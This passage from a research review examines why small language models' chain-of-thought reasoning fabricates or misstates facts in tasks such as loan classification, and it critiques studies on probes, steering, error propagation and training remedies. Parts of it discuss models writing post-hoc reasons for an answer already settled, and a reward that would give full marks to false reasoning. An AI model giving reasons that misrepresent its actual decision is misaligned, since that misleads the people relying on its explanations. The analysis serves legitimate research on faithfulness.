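A bigger difficulty for this explanation is that the loan record is in the prompt, so a model has no need to guess facts such as the number of missed payments. Pressure to answer therefore explains invented facts, such as "The applicant owns a home", better than misread ones. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar misreading, in which DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly found one. They attribute the mistake mainly to the model being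 poorly suited to the task. That problem is likely to be greater for small models, whereas the reward for guessing affects models of every size.

### Missing knowledge

A model can also fail because it lacks knowledge that more thinking can't supply. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, distinguish this from cases where the model can reach the answer but doesn't do so reliably. They tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Gemma 4 models on competition maths and graduate-level science. They stopped reasoning traces partway through and let the model continue several times from the same point. They called a problem an execution bottleneck if at least one continuation reached the right answer, and a knowledge bottleneck if none did.

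At various points in traces that had gone wrong, they then inserted one of three texts:

- a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check."
- a relevant hint from a much larger model, which did not reveal the answer
- a hint written for a different problem

At knowledge bottlenecks, the relevant hint helped far more than the prompt to reconsider, and the unrelated hint helped little. Knowledge bottlenecks were more common in science than in maths, as expected if they reflect missing facts. The small models' traces often included expressions of doubt, but these seldom led to improvement. The small models also made less use of relevant hints than larger models did, so supplying the missing information may not be enough to help them.

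The dividing line is rough. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, so some apparent knowledge bottlenecks were probably hard problems instead. A hint can also supply part of the reasoning along with a fact.

For the loan application, the missing information is likely to be the decision boundary. Suppose the lender accepts two missed payments but not three. The row doesn't contain this rule, and a model can't work it out by thinking about the row for longer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng use information theory to argue that extra thinking only processes what the prompt and the trained model already contain, so it can't add information about the right answer. This is consistent with the results on tables, where hiding the column names lowered accuracy and adding labelled examples raised it.

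But models often perform well below that limit. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models had stored a fact and, separately, whether they could recall it. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia passage that led up to the fact and asked it to supply the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact in four different ways without the passage. The best models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking. Thinking let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Larger models stored more facts, so a small model is more likely to lack a fact altogether.

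Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that thinking helps with recall in two ways. The model brings up related facts that lead it to the answer, and it does extra computation. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. Lanham and colleagues (2023) saw no such gain when they replaced an older model's traces with dots. Gekhman and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and two versions of Gemini 2.5, so their results may not apply to small models.

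Thinking might therefore help a model recall that missed payments often precede default, which may have appeared many times in its training data, but it can't reveal one lender's private cut-off. The missing cut-off also doesn't explain why a trace misstates the applicant's data, since a model that can't decide between the labels could still describe that data accurately. Some other factor, such as pressure to justify a label, is needed to explain the factual error.

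### Errors carried forward

An early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a trace has k steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If every step is right, the model gives the correct label with probability q. (In earlier formulas, q was the share of false traces.) If any step is wrong, the chain breaks, and the label is a coin flip between two equally common classes. Then:

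accuracy = p^k q + (1 − p^k)/2

With q at 0.95, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Chance that each step is right (p) | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 83% | 77% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| 0.98 | 92% | 91% | 87% |

If direct prompting is 80% accurate, a five-step trace improves on it only when p, the probability that each step is correct, is above about 0.92. A ten-step trace requires p above about 0.96. A small difference in reliability per step could therefore determine whether CoT helps or hurts. The calculation also predicts that accuracy falls as traces get longer, and that small models suffer most because they make more mistakes per step.

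#### Chains of 128 steps

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested how well models follow a long chain of inferences. The prompt lists rules of the form "If A then B", "If B then C" and so on, with random strings in place of the letters. Given that the first item holds, the model must say whether the last one does by answering "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". With 128 rules, 14 of the 16 models, including most of the small ones, were right at least 95% of the time.

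If the formula applies and q is 1, an accuracy of 95% over 128 steps requires p to be about 0.9992. Even the lowest score, 70% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, implies a p of about 0.993, at which a five-step trace would stay intact 96% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that small models fail simply because a chain is long.

The test has two serious weaknesses, however. All five models in the small instruction-tuned group scored 100%, but their output limit was 128 tokens, so they can't have written out 128 steps. And the correct answer was always "True", so a model could score 100% without following the rules. When Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the middle of the chain, making the correct answer "Indeterminate", the same five models scored zero. A model that always answers "True" would produce both results. These models clearly leaned towards "True", but they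 didn't always answer it, since two of them fell to 80% and 90% when the prompt contained many irrelevant rules.

The small reasoning models are better evidence, because they had room to write out the steps and sometimes gave other answers. Even so, a bias towards "True" seems to have affected their scores. The table lists the four with fewer than 10 billion parameters:

| Model | Correct on 128-step chains, % | Correct on contradictions, % |
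| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 95 | 67.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95 | 62.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70 | 72.5 |

The model that did best on long chains did worst on contradictions, and vice versa. This could be chance, since each model had only 20 trials on the chains and 40 on the contradictions, but it is what you would expect if the models differed mainly in how readily they answered "True".

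The steps are also much easier than those in a loan decision. Each rule points to exactly one other rule, whereas a loan trace has to compare amounts and weigh fields that support different decisions. A model can follow stated rules almost perfectly and still be unreliable at the steps a loan decision requires.

#### What happens after a mistake

The formula also assumes that a broken chain leaves a coin flip. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested what really happens by changing one step in a trace that had led to a correct answer. They deleted everything after the changed step and had the model continue from there. The continuation ended in a wrong answer this often for Gemma-2-9B:

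| Test | Wrong answers after a planted error, % |
| --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 3.9 |
| MMLU, academic questions with four options | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks | 40.9 |

The model usually recovered after the error, whereas random guessing would have been wrong about 75% of the time on MMLU and nearly always on GSM8K. The formula can account for this if the ½ is replaced with r, the chance of a correct label after a mistake. If r is 0.78, as on MMLU, five steps with a p of 0.90 give an accuracy of 88% instead of 77%, and CoT comfortably beats the direct prompt. But r can also be below ½. In the introduction's example, a false claim about missed payments left only a 20% chance of the correct label, which lowers the accuracy to 64%.

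Jia and Mu probably overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes. They planted errors only in problems the model had already solved, whereas real errors are more likely in problems the model finds hard. Their result on maths problems also differs sharply from that of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, who found that one false sum lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 56 points. The two studies used different models and planted different kinds of errors. Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator somewhere in a step, so the step's result may sometimes have stayed intact for the model to use.

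A model's earlier mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models do worse on long tasks when their own past errors remain in the prompt. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns improved its performance, but asking models to check themselves did not fully solve the problem. In the formula, this effect lowers r but leaves p^k unchanged, because it begins only after the first error.

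Evidence from errors that models make on their own is harder to interpret. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces. On one set of questions, 71.1% of traces with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of traces with at least one false fact. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. The gap shrank but did not disappear. A line fitted to the two success rates for each question had a slope of 0.86 instead of 1. The true gap may be smaller still, because each rate could rest on as few as ten traces, and random variation in such rates flattens a fitted line even when false facts have no effect.

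#### A wrong last line

The position of the mistake also matters. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models solutions to maths problems in which the working was correct but the final answer was wrong. Models of 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14B model Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Garcia also tested the effect of corrupting the last third of each solution. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solution contained a final answer line, but by only 4 when Garcia had removed that line beforehand.

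A small model may therefore copy the conclusion from a trace without following the steps that lead to it. In a loan trace, a final "so approve" could affect the model's answer more than any earlier statement about payments. The models in this test read solutions they had not written, and they may treat their own differently. Still, of the five explanations, this one has the clearest link to model size, because small models seem to make more mistakes and correct fewer of them.

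### Unfamiliar input

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that models reproduce patterns of reasoning from their training data and fail when a task departs from those patterns. To control the training data completely, the researchers, at Arizona State University, trained models from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters. The puzzles combine two operations:

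- Rotate: replace each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR.
- Shift: move the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

A model learned to write the string after the first operation, as its reasoning, and then the final answer. On combinations that it had practised, it got everything right. On new combinations of the same two operations, it got the full solution right 0.01% of the time. Its partial successes are more revealing:

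| Practised in training | Tested on | Reasoning correct, % | Answer correct, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All combinations except shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0 | 100 |

In the first row, the model correctly shifts APPLE to PPLEA but then continues with a combination it knows. If it rotates instead of shifting again, it answers CCYRN instead of PLEAP. In the second row, the model applies the operations in the order it practised, so its intermediate step, NCCYR, is wrong. Its final answer is still right because both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN. A model that has only copied a familiar procedure can therefore write a wrong step and still reach the correct answer.

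The models also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter than those in training, and inserting a meaningless symbol lowered their accuracy. A very small amount of training on the new combinations, about 0.015% of the data, fixed their failure on those combinations. The paper also proves an upper limit on error, which rises as the test data become less like the training data. A higher limit doesn't show that a model will make more errors, so the support for the argument comes from the experiments.

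Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects to drawing broad conclusions from these puzzles. The main model had only about 600,000 parameters, and Goedecke doubts that the results would carry over to models with billions. He also argues that the puzzles involve computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or backtrack from a mistake, as reasoning models do when they write "wait". Finally, he objects that the paper doesn't compare the models with people, who also rely on templates and struggle outside their field.

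In the current version of the paper, Zhao, Tan and colleagues partly answer the objection about size. They found similar failures in models of up to 3 billion parameters that they trained from scratch, and in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B after training them on the puzzles. But the larger models were still solving letter puzzles, so the point about language still applies. A model trained on millions of arguments in ordinary prose may combine them in ways that a model trained on two operations can't.

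If this explanation is right, a model judging loans would produce arguments with a familiar form but the wrong content. Its training data probably contains many sentences like "The applicant has a stable job, so the risk is low", and far fewer rows of bare fields with the lender's decision attached. The model might copy the form of such sentences and fill in whatever the row contains, which would lead to logical inconsistencies such as "three missed payments, which shows reliability". This would also help explain why the results of Azime and colleagues depended on how they turned loan records into text.

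Missing knowledge could produce the same errors, though. Researchers also can't easily measure how unfamiliar a loan row is, because most models' training data aren't public. The explanation isn't specific to small models either, since Zhao, Tan and colleagues found much the same pattern at every size they tested.

### A label settled before the reasoning

With answer-first prompting, the reasons can only justify a label that the model has already given. The same thing could happen with CoT prompting without being visible in the output. A model might favour "approve" as soon as it has read the row and then write a trace that supports that label.

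In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early labels in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions with two possible labels, such as whether a statement about sport is plausible. The researchers recorded each model's hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before it wrote any reasoning. They averaged the states that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no", then took the difference. They used this difference as a probe, a classifier that predicted the final answer to a new question from how closely the model's hidden state lined up with the difference.

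The table shows the range of the probes' AUROC across the five models and how much CoT changed accuracy on average.

| Task | AUROC before any reasoning | Average change in accuracy with CoT, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 |
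| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 |

On the first two tasks, probes could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the models wrote their reasoning, and CoT made little difference to average accuracy. The probes did much worse on the logic task, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer while writing.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning can still help when a probe can predict the model's answer beforehand. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from CoT on the logic task, more than any other model, even though its answers there were also the easiest to predict. The probe may detect only an initial answer that the model later confirms or corrects in its trace.

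#### Pushing a model towards the wrong label

To test whether this early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to or subtracted it from the hidden state while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, more often than a random change of the same size did. The traces that came with the reversed answers contained two faults that also appear in credit explanations. Some contained factual errors, such as a claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, which supported the label the model had been pushed towards. Others were logically inconsistent, although the facts they stated were true.

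This experiment is the most direct evidence that a preference for a label can produce false reasons. But the researchers kept pushing the model toward a label while it wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. They also imposed the wrong label themselves, so the experiment does not show how often models fit reasons to a wrong label of their own.

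Other tests in the same study suggest that the models' first preference was strong but not settled. When Cox and colleagues replaced traces with dots, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced a trace with one that argued for the opposite answer, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model, even though those answers could be predicted almost perfectly in advance.

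#### Early answers in small and large models

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and of smaller models trained on its solutions. On MMLU, the final answer was easiest to predict early in the trace for the largest model. For the 1.5B model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. This counts against the explanation that small models fabricate reasons mainly because they settle on an answer early, which implies that their answers should be at least as predictable at the start as those of large models. A small model may have too little knowledge to favor an answer at the start.

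Difficulty has a similar effect. A probe could read DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions long before the trace revealed them. On much harder science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved at about the same rate as that of another model reading the trace. For arithmetic, Garcia reports that models had settled on fewer than 5% of their final answers early.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng present a different sign of early commitment. In one of gpt-oss-20b's traces, a date that begins as "maybe in 2005" becomes "fairly sure" as the model adds invented details. This example fits the idea that a model defends an early guess. The paper also reports that the model's wrong final answers first appeared 17.2% of the way through the trace when it thought for longer, compared with 45.7% when it thought for less time. But the longer traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong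 answers came roughly three times later when measured in words. These averages therefore don't show that the model guesses sooner when it thinks for longer.

#### Early labels or carried errors?

A mistake in the trace should change a model's label if errors carry forward, but not if the model settled on the label early. Jia and Mu found both patterns in Gemma-2-9B, depending on the subject of the question. After a planted error, its answers were wrong 7.5% of the time on high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time on a set of miscellaneous world facts. They attribute nearly all of the variation their analysis explains to task difficulty, and very little to the type of error. They found the same trend in an 8B Llama model, while the 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions carried fewer errors forward.

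The two explanations may therefore apply to different applications from the same lender. If every field points towards "deny", a model could strongly favour that label before it starts to write, and a false sentence in the trace would probably not change the label. If the fields conflict, the model's initial preference would be weaker, and the same false sentence could determine the label.

Researchers could check this by training a probe on loan applications, sorting them by how confidently the probe predicts the label, and inserting the same false statement into each application's trace. If the statement changes only labels the probe predicted with low confidence, each explanation is right for some applications. If it changes high-confidence labels just as often, an early preference does little to keep a false trace from changing the label.

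## Experiments that change the prompt, the evidence or the training

Each explanation in the previous section suggests a remedy, so testing the remedy also tests the explanation. If a model reasons better when given facts it lacked, that suggests the lack of facts was part of the problem. But a remedy can also work for another reason, such as revealing the answer, and several of the trials below have this weakness.

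### Supplied evidence and self-critique

In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) analysed 10,734 reasoning traces from Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models wrote numbered steps before answering maths problems from GSM8K, science questions from ARC, and multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage.

Language models acting as judges gave each step 1 point if it was right, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A trace's score is the average of its step scores, and Advani calls a trace flawed if it scores below 0.8. In Advani's example, a model has to find 15% of 80. It first writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then writes that 80 × 0.2 = 12. The final answer is right, but both steps are wrong because the factor should be 0.15 and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

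The table shows the percentage of correct answers that came with flawed reasoning.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 45.8 | 47.0 | 61.4 |
| GSM8K | 44.3 | 59.2 | 62.7 |
| HotpotQA | 60.5 | 59.4 | 83.8 |
| Average | 50.2 | 55.2 | 69.3 |

The GSM8K figures are hard to believe because Wei and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind at most two of 50 correct answers on the same test. The judges' instructions may explain the difference. According to the paper's supplement, the judges had to decide whether a reference text "fully and correctly supported" each step, and for GSM8K this text was a breakdown of the correct solution. A model that solved the problem by another valid method could therefore fail. Advani reports substantial agreement among the judges but doesn't compare their scores with human ones.

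Advani then tried three changes to the prompt. Supplying evidence raised the reasoning scores by 0.51 to 0.93 standard deviations on HotpotQA and by 0.23 to 0.43 on GSM8K, but made almost no difference on ARC. Telling the model to review its reasoning for flaws lowered the scores by an average of 0.14 standard deviations, and telling it to verify each step lowered them by 0.15.

The evidence was ideal. On GSM8K it was the solution breakdown itself, so the gain there does little to show whether the models had lacked facts. HotpotQA is a better test because the models received only the supporting sentences from Wikipedia. But the judges checked each step against those same sentences, so a model could raise its score by copying them.

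Advani suggests that self-critique fails because small models can write text that looks like reflection but can't judge their own work. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that self-correction works less well when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, especially in smaller models. This fits the credit study, in which Llama-3.2-3B did not improve when it reviewed its reasons one by one. But Advani's prompt asked for the review in the same reply as the solution. If the software counted remarks from the review as steps, the judges could have marked them down for having no support in the reference text.

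#### Fewer calculation errors, a larger share of hallucinations

When the models were given evidence, calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 52.7% of all errors, while hallucinations, here meaning fabricated information, rose from 25.2% to 29.7%. Because these are shares, the models didn't necessarily hallucinate more often. Removing 27% of the calculation errors and no others would have produced shares of 52.7% and 30.2%, almost exactly what Advani reports.

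Under self-critique, the share of hallucinations rose to 27.2% while the reasoning scores fell. In that case the models probably did hallucinate more.

#### Evidence that the model doesn't use

Small models can also fail to use the evidence they receive. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B factual questions with passages. The first passage always contained the text of the answer, and the prompt did not ask for reasoning. The model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously got wrong, and it lost 41.6% of the answers it had previously got right. Its overall accuracy still rose by 4.2 points because it had known few answers before.

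These results probably understate what the model can do. Pandey required an exact match with the expected answer, and accepting wordy or partial answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The passages are a bigger problem. Pandey searched only about 2% of English Wikipedia for the text of each answer, yet found a match for 75.6% of the questions, so many passages probably contained the right words by coincidence and didn't support the answer.

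### Rules learned from mistakes

The facts a model needs to classify a network record are unlikely to be in Wikipedia. Islam and Dina (2026), in *SERA-IDS*, instead built a library of rules from a small model's own mistakes:

1. Llama 3.1 8B classifies 50,000 labelled training records.
2. Whenever it makes a mistake, it sees the correct label and writes a rule for telling the two classes apart.
3. A filter rejects rules that get weak support from four simulated security tools.
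4. For each new record, software finds the 20 most similar rules and keeps the closest one for each class, up to five in total.
5. The classifying model receives the record, these rules and a comparison of their conditions with the record, then chooses a class.

The thresholds in a rule are values from the record that the model misclassified. If a value is below the median, the condition is "at most this value", and otherwise it is "at least this value". For the loan application from the introduction, a rule might be "income at most 2,400 euros, missed payments at least 3: deny, not approve". Such a rule is close to a stored, labelled example.

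The library made a very large difference. The table shows macro-F1, in per cent, for the record alone, MA-IDS and SERA-IDS. MA-IDS, an earlier system by the same team, retrieves a single rule written in ordinary prose.

| Model | NF-BoT-IoT, 5 classes | NF-ToN-IoT, 10 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 / 69.6 / 86.5 | 3.8 / 64.3 / 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.8 / 63.4 / 83.5 | 1.9 / 78.6 / 83.4 |
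| Phi-4 14B | 9.3 / 29.8 / 69.5 | 6.2 / 15.3 / 87.7 |

Without the library, Qwen2.5 had an average recall of 9.99% across the ten classes of NF-ToN-IoT, the score a model gets by giving nearly every record the same label. All three models could tell the classes apart when they had the library, although Llama had written the rules that all three used. This is good evidence that the models lacked information about the boundaries between classes.

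The result is weaker evidence that the models can reason with rules. SERA-IDS retrieves labelled cases similar to the new record, so copying the label of the closest one might work well. Islam and Dina didn't test this, and they didn't train a conventional classifier on the same 50,000 records. They also changed the form and the number of rules together, so the gain over MA-IDS could come from either. They didn't evaluate any written reasoning, so the study can't show whether the library would make a model's explanations more truthful.

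The exact scores are also uncertain. Islam and Dina describe a test set with equal numbers of examples from each class, except rare ones. Llama's accuracy of 84.7% would limit its average recall to about 91%, even if two of the five NF-BoT-IoT classes were rare and it recognised them perfectly. The paper reports an average recall of 94.8%, so the classes must have been less balanced than described, or the two measures must have covered different outputs.

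### Rewarding the right label

A model can learn about tables through training, without any addition to the prompt. In *TabXLLM*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B-Base to reason about a row and then label it. The model received 1 point for a correct label, 0.1 for a wrong label in the required format and 0 for anything else. The score did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so "The applicant has never missed a payment, so deny" would receive full marks on the loan application.

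The method relies on the fact that reordering the columns doesn't change the correct label. For each row, the model writes five responses to each of four column orders, and training favours the responses that score above average. The method gives most of the weight to comparisons across all 20 responses, because when all five responses to one order are wrong, comparing them with each other gives no training signal, but comparing them with correct responses to the other orders does. With the same number of responses, the method was 7.8 points more accurate than standard reinforcement learning with shuffled columns.

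Cai and colleagues trained three other models in this way. The table shows the models' average percentage accuracy before and after training, first on 53 tables that they had not trained on and then on 50 tables for which they had training rows.

| Model | New tables | Tables with training rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (TabXLLM) | 50.8 → 70.2 | 49.9 → 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.1 → 60.8 | 47.0 → 82.3 |
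| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.8 → 60.5 | 20.7 → 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 56.4 → 61.8 | 60.1 → 76.2 |

Some of this gain comes from learning to answer in the right format. Mistral's starting score of about 21% is so low that many of its outputs probably contained no readable label. Qwen3-8B-Base also has no instruction tuning. TabXLLM beat it by 19.4 points on the new tables, but beat the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which scored 57.7%, by only 12.6.

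Accuracy can also rise if a model learns to prefer the more common label. When predicting which bank customers would leave, TabXLLM scored 79.6% with no examples and with 32. TabLLM, an older model, also scored 79.6% with 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples. Both models most likely predicted that every customer would stay. On German credit records, where 70% of customers are good risks, TabXLLM scored 71% after training. Macro-F1 would show how often this happened, but Cai and colleagues report only accuracy for classification.

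They describe the model's reasoning as transparent but did not test whether it was truthful or faithful. The results therefore show that this training improves the model's labels, but not that it reduces fabricated reasoning.

### Training on reasons that follow a decision tree

Yi and colleagues did measure faithfulness. Their method, ReSS, starts by training a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of tests to the fields. For the loan application, the path through the tree might be "missed payments above 1.5, income below 2,700 euros". GPT-4.1 receives the row, the correct label and this path, and writes reasons that follow the path. The researchers then train Qwen2.5-3B on these texts to write the reasons before the label. They used only rows that the tree had classified correctly.

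They also created extra training rows by changing values without leaving the path. The table shows the percentage accuracy of several ways of training the same 3B model on medical and financial records, with XGBoost in the last row for comparison.

| Method | Home loans | Diabetes | German credit | Alzheimer's | Loan default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training, direct prompt | 51.1 | 70.1 | 30.0 | 64.9 | 34.5 |
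| Labels only | 80.3 | 73.6 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 77.6 |
| Reasons written without a path | 78.0 | 77.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Reward for correct labels | 75.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 | 74.8 | 78.4 |
| ReSS without extra rows | 82.3 | 81.4 | 76.7 | 75.8 | 78.7 |
| ReSS | 82.8 | 85.7 | 77.7 | 76.1 | 80.1 |
| XGBoost | 77.4 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

A model trained to write reasons beat one trained on labels alone on only two of the five datasets when GPT-4.1 wrote the training reasons without a path. It won on all five, by an average of 3.7 points, when GPT-4.1 was given the path and before any extra rows were added. Three of the test sets have only 62 to 100 rows, so small differences on those may be due to chance.

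Two of the German credit scores suggest that the model gave every customer the same label. Before training, it scored exactly 30.0% on all three random splits of the data, the score for calling every customer a bad risk. After training with a reward for correct labels, it scored exactly 70.0% on all three, the score for calling every customer a good risk. The reward seems to have reversed the model's bias without teaching it to distinguish good risks from bad ones.

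Including the path in GPT-4.1's prompt, without training, didn't help consistently. It raised accuracy by 8.2 points on Alzheimer's records and lowered it by 2.6 on diabetes. Yi and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn from such paths in training. A path may also help little in a prompt because it gives the relevant fields and cut-offs but not the label they lead to.

#### Were the reasons faithful?

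Yi and colleagues found no invented fields or wrong values in the trained model's steps, and false comparisons in 0.2% to 1.8% of them. They didn't report these rates for the untrained model, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also didn't measure logical inconsistencies, which were the more common fault in the hand-checked credit explanations.

A test of faithfulness replaced up to four fields with "unknown" and had the model reason again. Hiding fields that the reasoning had mentioned reduced accuracy sharply, while hiding other fields hardly changed it. The reasoning therefore tends to name fields that matter for the label. This doesn't prove that the written steps determined the label, since the model could be using the same fields directly from the row.

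The model trained on reasons without a path did worse on this test. On the Alzheimer's records, hiding fields it had mentioned barely lowered its accuracy, and sometimes lowered it less than hiding fields it hadn't mentioned. But it mentioned an average of 14 of the 25 fields, so hiding four still left about ten of them visible, and some of those probably carried similar information. Part of its lower score may therefore reflect longer explanations rather than less faithful ones.

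Background knowledge also contributed to the trained model's accuracy. When GPT-4.1 wrote the training texts with names such as "Feature A" in place of the real feature names, the trained model was only about as accurate as the decision tree.

### When instruction tuning reverses the effect

An earlier stage of training can determine whether CoT helps. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on programming problems. The CoT prompt added a comment telling the model to think step by step before writing the code. The table shows the percentage of 164 problems each model solved with the direct prompt and then with CoT.

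| Qwen2.5-Coder | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 9.8 → 23.2 | 64.6 → 49.4 |
| 7B | 17.7 → 34.1 | 84.1 → 83.5 |
| 14B | 15.9 → 44.5 | 84.1 → 86.6 |

CoT raised the 1.5B base model's score by 13.4 points, but after instruction tuning it lowered the score by 15.2. There was no significant loss at 7B or 14B. CoT also made no significant difference to either version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, so the reversal isn't a general property of small models.

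About a third of the drop in accuracy came from the limit of 512 output tokens. CoT made the instruction-tuned 1.5B model's outputs longer, and the share that hit the limit before completing the code rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. All of those failed. Among the outputs that finished, the share of correct solutions still fell from 66.7% to 52.3%.

The base model's gain may have little to do with reasoning. With CoT, its average output fell from 317 tokens to 253, and fewer outputs hit the limit. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that the base model treats the CoT instruction as an ordinary code comment, which helps it finish the program.

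In classification too, a test of CoT on one version of a model may not apply to another version of the same size. The size of the loss doesn't carry over, because a program has to be complete to work, whereas a label is only a word or two. Truncation can still matter if a long trace uses up the output limit before the model reaches the label.

#### Choosing a prompt for each problem

Ghoshal and colleagues also trained a small network to choose one of 12 prompts for each problem. The options include the direct prompt, CoT and "As an expert Python programmer". The network takes the model's hidden state at an early layer as input, before the model writes any code, and predicts which prompts will lead to a correct solution. Training it requires running all 12 prompts on problems with known solutions.

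This method significantly outperformed CoT in only one of eight tests. With this method, the instruction-tuned 1.5B Qwen model solved 53.7% of the 82 test problems, compared with 34.1% with CoT and 47.6% with the direct prompt. The model solved 56.1% when given the "expert" prompt for every problem, so choosing a prompt for each problem was no better than using one good prompt throughout.

### Reasoning only when it is likely to help

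In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, Zheng and Chen (2026) tested a similar idea on a task closer to classification. Qwen3.5-4B answered 768 questions on logic, reading passages and science by choosing from a fixed set of answers. They added a small trained component that converts the model's hidden state into a probability for each answer, either before any reasoning or partway through a trace.

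A second component determines whether the model starts reasoning. It estimates the chance that reasoning will correct a wrong answer and subtracts the chance that it will make a right answer wrong. The model starts reasoning if the difference is large enough and stops once one answer is probable enough. With two labels, the main setting would require a probability of about 95% to stop.

| Method | Accuracy, % | Seconds per question |
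| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 71.0 | 0.08 |
| Selective reasoning | 84.4 | 5.05 |
| Always reason, up to 1,024 tokens | 85.6 | 9.41 |

Selective reasoning saved nearly half the time but was slightly less accurate than always reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 14.6 points on these questions, so skipping it could do little to improve accuracy. The method could be more useful for tasks where CoT often turns correct answers into wrong ones, such as the safety task on which Llama-3-8B lost accuracy. Selective reasoning would raise accuracy there only if the model's hidden state can be used to predict which items will benefit from reasoning.

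Neither study tested its method on table rows. A simpler approach is to try both prompts on some labelled records and use the better one for the whole task, since Guo and colleagues found that the effect of CoT differs between datasets. Self-consistency is another option, but it typically improved their results on film reviews by only 1% to 2%.

All these methods need labelled data. Zheng and Chen used 1,280 labelled questions to fit and tune theirs. On the German credit records, XGBoost with 800 labelled rows reached 77.0%, within a point of ReSS.
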